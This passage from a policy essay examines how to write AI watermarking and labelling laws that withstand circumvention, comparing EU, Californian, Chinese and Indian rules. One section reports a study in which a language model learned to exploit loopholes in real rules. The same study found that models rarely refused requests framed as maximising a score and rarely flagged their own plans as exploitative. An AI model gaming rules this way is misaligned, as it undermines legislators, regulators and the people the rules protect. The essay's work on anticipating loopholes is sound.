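The theory also requires the rule itself to cause the avoidance. This is testable because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, limits its text watermark to the EU. If the mandate drives people away, Europeans should be more likely than people elsewhere to leave ChatGPT for unmarked tools or to use programs that remove watermarks. If usage follows the same course in Europe as elsewhere over the next year or two, it will show that most users do not mind the burden.

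## Writing rules that expect to be circumvented

A fraudster with enough to gain will get past any marking rule. Legislators therefore have to decide how hard to make evasion for fraudsters, and how much of the resulting burden honest users and small companies should bear. By Kane's condition, people avoid a rule when avoidance saves them more than it costs. Legislators can make workarounds more expensive or shorten the time for which they are profitable.

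Current laws already contain several provisions that do this, though no law contains all of them.

| Provision | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for how well marks work | Yes | Hidden marks must be extraordinarily difficult to remove, where feasible | No; the measures specify a label and a metadata record | Provenance data must be permanent, where feasible |
| Duties beyond the generating company | Deployers | Licensees; large platforms from 2027; camera makers from 2028 | Platforms and users | Large platforms |
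| Ban on removing marks | Only in the voluntary Code | Large platforms may not strip provenance data, from 2027 | Yes, including removal tools | Platforms may not let users remove labels |
| Tests in ordinary use | Signatories of the Code test their own marks | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |
| Scheduled revision | Code, at least every two years | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |
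| Expiry date | None on the duties | On one exemption, in 2029 | None apparent | None apparent |
| General clause against avoidance | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |

### Standards for how well a mark must work

A law can name a technique, such as signed metadata, or state what any technique must achieve. A named technique is easy for companies to install and for officials to check, but the rule goes out of date when the technology does. That was one reason California rewrote its act within two months of its start.

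The European Commission's Code of Practice combines the two approaches. It requires two layers of marking on images, audio and video until a single technique can meet all four legal requirements. A company may use its own technique instead if it can prove to the authorities, on recognised benchmarks, that the technique works at least as well. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes a similar loosening during drafting. The second draft required a watermark that anyone could read, and the final text keeps it only as one of several ways to make detectors work together.

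Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities can review. The Code has a demanding list of ordinary handling that marks should survive, including screenshots, printing and scanning, filming a screen, and translating a text into another language and back. But it sets no pass rate, and companies decide which deliberate attacks are plausible enough to test.

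In *Sedimentary Innovation*, a chapter of a 2017 book on financial regulation, the legal scholar Cristie Ford warns that such standards need officials who can judge the results. Before the 2008 crisis, British bank supervisors relied on broad principles, and an American programme for investment banks left much of the detail to the firms. Ford argues that the officials could not keep up with the firms' innovations and in effect left the firms to regulate themselves. An AI authority that cannot run its own robustness tests would likewise have to trust each company's report.

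### A general clause against avoidance

Legislators can close known gaps one at a time. Yew and colleagues recommend stating that an AI system still falls under the AI Act even if a person or a simple program stands between it and the public. They would also add criteria to the exemptions and have independent bodies, not the companies, assess risk.

The exemption for human-reviewed text shows how much such criteria matter. Freshfields notes that publishers who sign the Code must document how they organise reviews, but need not record each one. This saves newsrooms paperwork, but an authority that doubts a particular article was reviewed may have no record to check.

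A general clause would also cover unforeseen gaps. Britain's version for tax applies only when nobody could reasonably regard using a scheme as a reasonable course of action. That test suits schemes whose only purpose is to save tax. It would do little about the shop that has a language model write ten thousand answers in advance, because the shop can say prepared answers are faster and contain fewer mistakes than a live chatbot's. It would work better against a company that splits one service into two only to stay under a size threshold.

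The EU's AI Act has no anti-circumvention clause, although one of its recitals gives preventing circumvention as a reason for covering foreign providers. European courts have their own doctrine against circumvention, however. In a 2000 case about a German company that exported potato products to Switzerland, collected an EU export subsidy and had the goods brought straight back, the EU's top court held that a company loses such a benefit if it met the formal conditions artificially, in order to obtain the benefit, and defeated the purpose of the rule. But the court has also said that a penalty needs a clear legal basis. A judge could perhaps order an artificially split service to mark its output, but would find it hard to fine the service for the earlier months when it did not.

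A narrow clause avoids most of this uncertainty. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, forbids companies from dividing their services to stay below its size thresholds. Any labelling law with a threshold could easily copy that clause.

### Duties along the chain

A mark helps a viewer only if the generator adds it, the platform keeps it and the platform's software reads it. Suppose that generators mark 90% of AI images, that 80% of those marks survive the upload, and that platforms read 70% of the survivors. The share of AI images that end up with a label is

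0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

If platforms have no duty and read only 10%, the share falls to about 7%, however well the generators do. Duties at several points therefore do more than a stricter duty at one. The EU is weak on this point because the Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

California covers more of the chain. Its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* originally required providers to bind their licensees by contract to keep hidden marking working. A provider that learned a licensee had disabled the marking had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. The September rewrite allows time for repairs before revocation, but neither version requires providers to check whether the marking still works. Since providers have the detector, requiring them to test a small sample of each licensee's output would close this gap cheaply.

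The 2025 amendments also cover sites that offer models for download. According to PolicyRisk's *California AB 853*, from January 2027 these sites may not knowingly offer a generative system that lacks the required disclosures. The duty falls on organisations that officials can find, unlike the anonymous people who modify models. The word "knowingly" limits this duty, and the rule on licensees has the same limit.

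Rules for cameras mark genuine content instead. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must add a hidden record to photographs and recordings by default, but must let users turn it off. This option matters for someone who photographs police violence and does not want the file to reveal which device took it. It also means that a genuine picture may carry no record, as may pictures from older cameras, which will remain in use for many years.

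### Bans on removal, and records outside the file

China's measures go furthest, forbidding malicious removal of marks and the supply of tools for it. India's rules bind the platforms. In the EU, only the Code deals with removal. Its signatories promise not to sell or promote tools meant to circumvent marks. They also promise that their terms of use will forbid tampering with metadata, with exceptions for purposes such as security research. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough.

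American copyright law offers some evidence of what a ban on tools can achieve. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits products designed mainly to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, or marketed for that purpose. In 2009 a federal judge stopped the company RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs, but free programs that do the same are still easy to find. A ban on tools that remove AI marks would probably also drive out commercial sellers while free software remained available. It would still help, because a casual user is more likely to pay a website than to install a program from a code-sharing site.

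Such a ban can also keep people from reporting the weaknesses they find. In 2000 a music-industry group invited the public to try to remove its audio watermarks, and a team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten said it had succeeded. In 2001 the recording industry warned that publishing the method could break the 1998 act. The team withdrew its paper from a conference and presented it only months later. A ban on removing AI marks therefore needs an explicit exemption for research, like the one in the Code's terms.

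A provider can also store a copy or compact fingerprint of everything its system generates, where no remover can reach it, and have its detector look for a match. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested this method for text in 2023. Using a database of 15 million stored outputs, they recognised 80% to 97% of passages that software had paraphrased, while wrongly flagging about 1% of human writing. This is a large improvement over most text watermarks, which paraphrasing defeats.

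The drawback of logging is that it creates a store of what millions of people have asked a machine to write, including letters to doctors and lawyers. Freshfields notes that the Code's first draft required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary" and that the final version makes it optional. Signatories that keep logs must give users control over what goes into them, which protects privacy but also lets people who intend to deceive opt out.

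Detectors involve a similar trade-off. Under the Code, a provider must delete submitted content once the check is finished, and TechInformed describes comparable limits in California. The provider therefore cannot study the damaged or disguised files people submit without their consent. Protecting users' privacy seems worth this loss, because fact-checkers and journalists often handle sensitive material, and providers can collect such files in other ways.

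### Random tests and a check on results

Regulators eventually had cars tested on ordinary roads, and officials could test marks similarly. They could open a consumer account, generate a few hundred images, post them on the main platforms, download them a day later and run the provider's detector. The provider could not easily tell these images from anyone else's. Signatories of the Code must already test their marks before launch and regularly afterwards, in conditions representative of real use, but they run the tests themselves and can choose whether to involve independent experts.

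Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, used a simulation with entirely synthetic data to study which kinds of enforcement discourage firms from operating close to the legal limit. In each run, 80 simulated firms compete for 240 rounds, choosing among seven strategies that range from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Each firm uses a simple learning algorithm to favour strategies that have been profitable, and firms also copy successful rivals. The simulation assumes that conduct close to the legal limit is cheaper for the firm and more harmful to consumers.

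The main measure is the share of firms whose conduct is only just legal. This share rose from 0.367 under vague rules to 0.411 under clear, machine-readable rules, and the simulation's index of consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202. Clearer rules also let the regulator measure conduct more accurately. In its own data, the share rose from 0.281 to 0.403, nearly three times the true increase. If an agency introduces precise rules and then sees more firms close to the limit, better measurement may therefore explain part of the increase.

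Routine updating barely helped. When the simulated regulator adjusted the limit and the number of audits in response to what it saw, firms moved to the new limit. The share just inside it changed by −0.002, indistinguishable from zero, and harm fell slightly, to 0.194.

Another design combined updating with randomised audits and a check on results, which triggered a review when signs of actual harm appeared, even if the firm was within the rules. Compared with clear rules that never changed, it lowered the share just inside the line by 0.032 and harm by 0.025, without a larger audit budget. In separate runs, most of the reduction in harm came from the check on results. Harm was 0.177 with the full design, 0.179 without the randomness and 0.197 without the check. With neither feature but a third more audits, harm was 0.196.

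These effects are modest. About 80% of the firms' choices were still edge strategies, and the reduction in clustering disappeared when the simulation counted a wider band as "just inside the line". The new design was also more burdensome, even with the same audit budget, because the rate of interventions rose from 0.041 to 0.098 and each one takes time. He recommends giving firms reasons for each intervention and a chance to contest it.

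The simulation cannot predict how AI companies will behave, since its results depend on the costs and harms assigned to each strategy. But if it is right that the check on results matters most, a labelling authority needs a result it can check. Nobody can count deceptions directly, so the closest practical substitute is the share of files that still carry a working mark after a day on a real platform. An authority could also publish the required pass rate but choose at random which kinds of ordinary handling to test each time. Companies would then know what the law demands but could not tune their marks to a single test.

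### Revision dates and expiry dates

Ford explains why regulators often act late when technology changes in small steps. An official who wants to intervene has to show why today's small change matters when yesterday's did not, so officials tend to wait for a disaster. A fixed review date removes the need to show this.

The European Commission says that its AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined procedure for updates. Two years is a long time when removal services can appear within a week. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to correct shortcomings that outsiders report and substantiate. It would help more if, for example, the AI Office had to start a review within two months of anyone publishing a method that removes a particular mark from most files. But companies could then plan less far ahead, and somebody could force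 expensive changes by publishing an attack that works only in a laboratory. Officials should therefore reproduce the attack before the review begins.

An expiry date is a stronger tool, because the rule ends unless lawmakers renew it. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. An expiry date on the deposit ceilings would have forced their supporters to defend them every few years. But a company that expects a marking duty to lapse has less reason to invest in good marks, and its lobbyists only have to prevent a vote on renewal.

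Expiry dates work better for exemptions than for duties. California's exemption for assistive speech tools ends in January 2029, so those who benefit from it will have to show that they still need it. Under the Code, companies may similarly restrict access to their text detectors only until more reliable ones become standard.

Since 2000, American copyright law has used exemptions that expire unless renewed. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which exemptions to the ban on breaking digital locks to grant or renew. In 2012 the Librarian ended the exemption for unlocking newly bought mobile phones, and Congress restored it in 2014 after a public outcry. Automatic expiry can hurt people who have done nothing wrong, and small groups may lack the money to argue for renewal each time.

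### Searching a draft law for loopholes

Most workarounds come to light only after a rule takes effect. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could find them earlier. Its benchmark, SocioHack, includes 32 real rules, on subjects from drug patents to airline tickets, whose loopholes the authorities or companies later closed. The researchers gave a model a role, a scoring system and the rule without its later amendments, but did not tell it to look for loopholes.

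The model wrote a plan, and a second model simulated its consequences and scored them. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, then adjusted the first model. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the software patched the rule to close it for the next round.

The trained model rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes, and about 91% of the strategies it found matched a real amendment. In the airline case, where the goal was to reach a destination cheaply, one of the model's strategies was to buy a ticket to a more distant city, get off at the connection, and take only hand luggage, because checked bags would travel on to the final stop. Its strategies for this case together matched nine of the ten amendments.

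When the researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five of the rules, the model's scores levelled off early, but it kept finding new loopholes despite the patches. Later plans often reused the same trick in a form that satisfied the wording of the patch, because many patches described how a trick looked instead of removing the incentive to use it. Making penalties up to 20 times heavier delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found.

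The 61% overstates what training achieved and perhaps what a model could do with a new law. The same model without training found 54% in the same number of attempts. Many of these loopholes are famous, so the model may have recalled some of them from its training text. On 20 invented worlds with planted loopholes, the trained model found 52% and the untrained model found 61%. The endless patching is also partly a product of the set-up, in which another language model wrote the patches and no court could interpret a rule by its purpose.

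Even so, a tool that finds half the loopholes in a draft would be useful to a legislature. For a labelling law, legislative staff could give a model the rule's text, its penalties and a description of a provider that wants to spend as little as possible on marking, then collect the plans it produces. Liu and colleagues stress that experts must check each plan, since a model can propose schemes that no court would accept. Ford's chapter supports attaching an independent "contrarian" to a regulator to point out its mistaken assumptions, and that person would be well placed to do this work.

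People who want to avoid the rules can use the same tools. Models usually refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused requests to maximise a score under the rules. When asked to criticise its own plans, the trained model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

Suppose that a draft contains ten loopholes, that the legislature's search finds and closes each with a probability of 61%, and that an avoider's search later finds each remaining one with the same probability. If the two searches are independent, the expected number that the avoider can use falls from 6.1 to

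10 × 0.39 × 0.61 ≈ 2.4

But the avoider needs only one loophole. The probability of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.39 × 0.61)¹⁰, or about 93%, compared with nearly 100% if the legislature had not searched.

The legislature's search for loopholes and the avoider's will probably overlap, which favours the legislature. If both use the same model, the avoider will mostly find loopholes that the final text has already closed. This advantage lasts until a stronger model comes out, so officials would have to repeat the search with each new generation. They should also keep confidential any loophole they find but cannot yet close.

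### One clause, five workarounds

Suppose a legislature drafts this clause: "Services with over a million users must watermark output." Lumen, an imaginary company, runs an image and text generator with 1.8 million monthly users and wants to avoid the expense of watermarking.

First, Lumen moves half its customers to a new brand, so that each service has 900,000 users. The legislature can respond by adding up the users of all services under common control, but this makes users harder to count. Suppose another company has two brands with 600,000 users each, and 300,000 people use both. It serves 900,000 people and should be exempt, but it can prove this only by matching its customers' accounts across the brands, which is bad for privacy. The legislature could instead count such people twice and accept that the rule will catch some smaller firms. California removed its threshold, which makes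 counting unnecessary but puts the same duty on a student's free image tool.

Lumen next adds a watermark so faint that ordinary compression destroys it. The legislature responds with a performance standard that requires a free detector to find the mark in nine of ten files after ordinary sharing. If an official tests 100 files and requires 90 successes, a compliant company whose marks survive exactly 90% of the time will fail about four times in ten by chance. Lowering the pass mark to 85 cuts that to about 4%, but a company whose marks survive only 80% of the time will then pass about 13% of the time. Testing 400 files and requiring 340 successes brings both errors below 1%. The test costs the authority little, but a small provider may have to buy a robust watermark and a detector from somebody else.

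The standard also needs an exception for short text, because no current watermark is reliable on it. If the law exempts passages under 200 tokens, as the Code does, Lumen can deliver an essay in ten 150-token pieces. To prevent this, the legislature has to count everything generated for one request as a single text.

Lumen then closes its own service and licenses its model to fifty small apps, none of which has more than 100,000 users. The legislature can count the users of every app that runs on the model and make Lumen responsible for keeping the marks on. Lumen would need contracts with the apps and regular spot checks. Checking 100 files per app would mean 5,000 files a month, which software can do.

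If Lumen instead publishes the model for anyone to download, the legislature has no good way left to fix the rule. Developers can build a watermark into a model so that there is no separate marking step to delete, but researchers have removed such marks by training the model a little further. Holding Lumen liable for what strangers do with the model would probably stop it, and many more careful developers, from publishing models. That would hurt researchers and small companies that rely on open models, while fraudsters could keep using the models already in circulation. The legislature would do better to require Lumen to include marking software and to accept that some output will go unmarked.

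| Workaround | Repair | Main cost | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two brands | Count all services under common control | Matching accounts, or catching smaller firms | Disputes over who controls a company |
| Faint watermark | Minimum detection rate after ordinary sharing | Testing, and better marks for small providers | Deliberate removal |
| Essay in short pieces | Count each request as one text | Tracking requests | Users who split their own requests |
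| Licensing to small apps | Count the apps' users; provider checks their marks | Contracts and spot checks | Apps that hide which model they use |
| Free download | Include marking software | Little | Anyone can switch it off |

The nine-word clause now needs a page of text and guidance on what "ordinary sharing" means. Large companies can employ lawyers to read it, so each fix gives them a slight advantage over smaller competitors.

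### Certainty, small firms and speech

The EU reduces this problem by letting a company either follow the Code's detailed list of measures or show in its own way that it complies. Some requirements are looser for small providers. For example, those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users for detection if the detector is expensive to run, but they may never charge authorities, journalists or researchers.

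A company whose marks have stopped working can defend itself by showing that it followed a detailed list. The Code limits this danger by stating that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. An authority can therefore still act against a signatory, although one that has done everything on the list would have a strong argument for a small fine or none.

Visible labels raise a different problem, at least in the US, where courts generally accept short, factual disclosures in commercial speech but examine rules that burden political speech more strictly. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, which required satirical videos to carry a notice at least as large as the largest other text. The judge found that the notice would fill the screen in many videos, but left in place a requirement for a spoken notice in audio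 recordings. A drafter who wants a tight rule therefore takes less legal risk by raising the standard for hidden marks, which do not interrupt anyone's message, than by making labels bigger.
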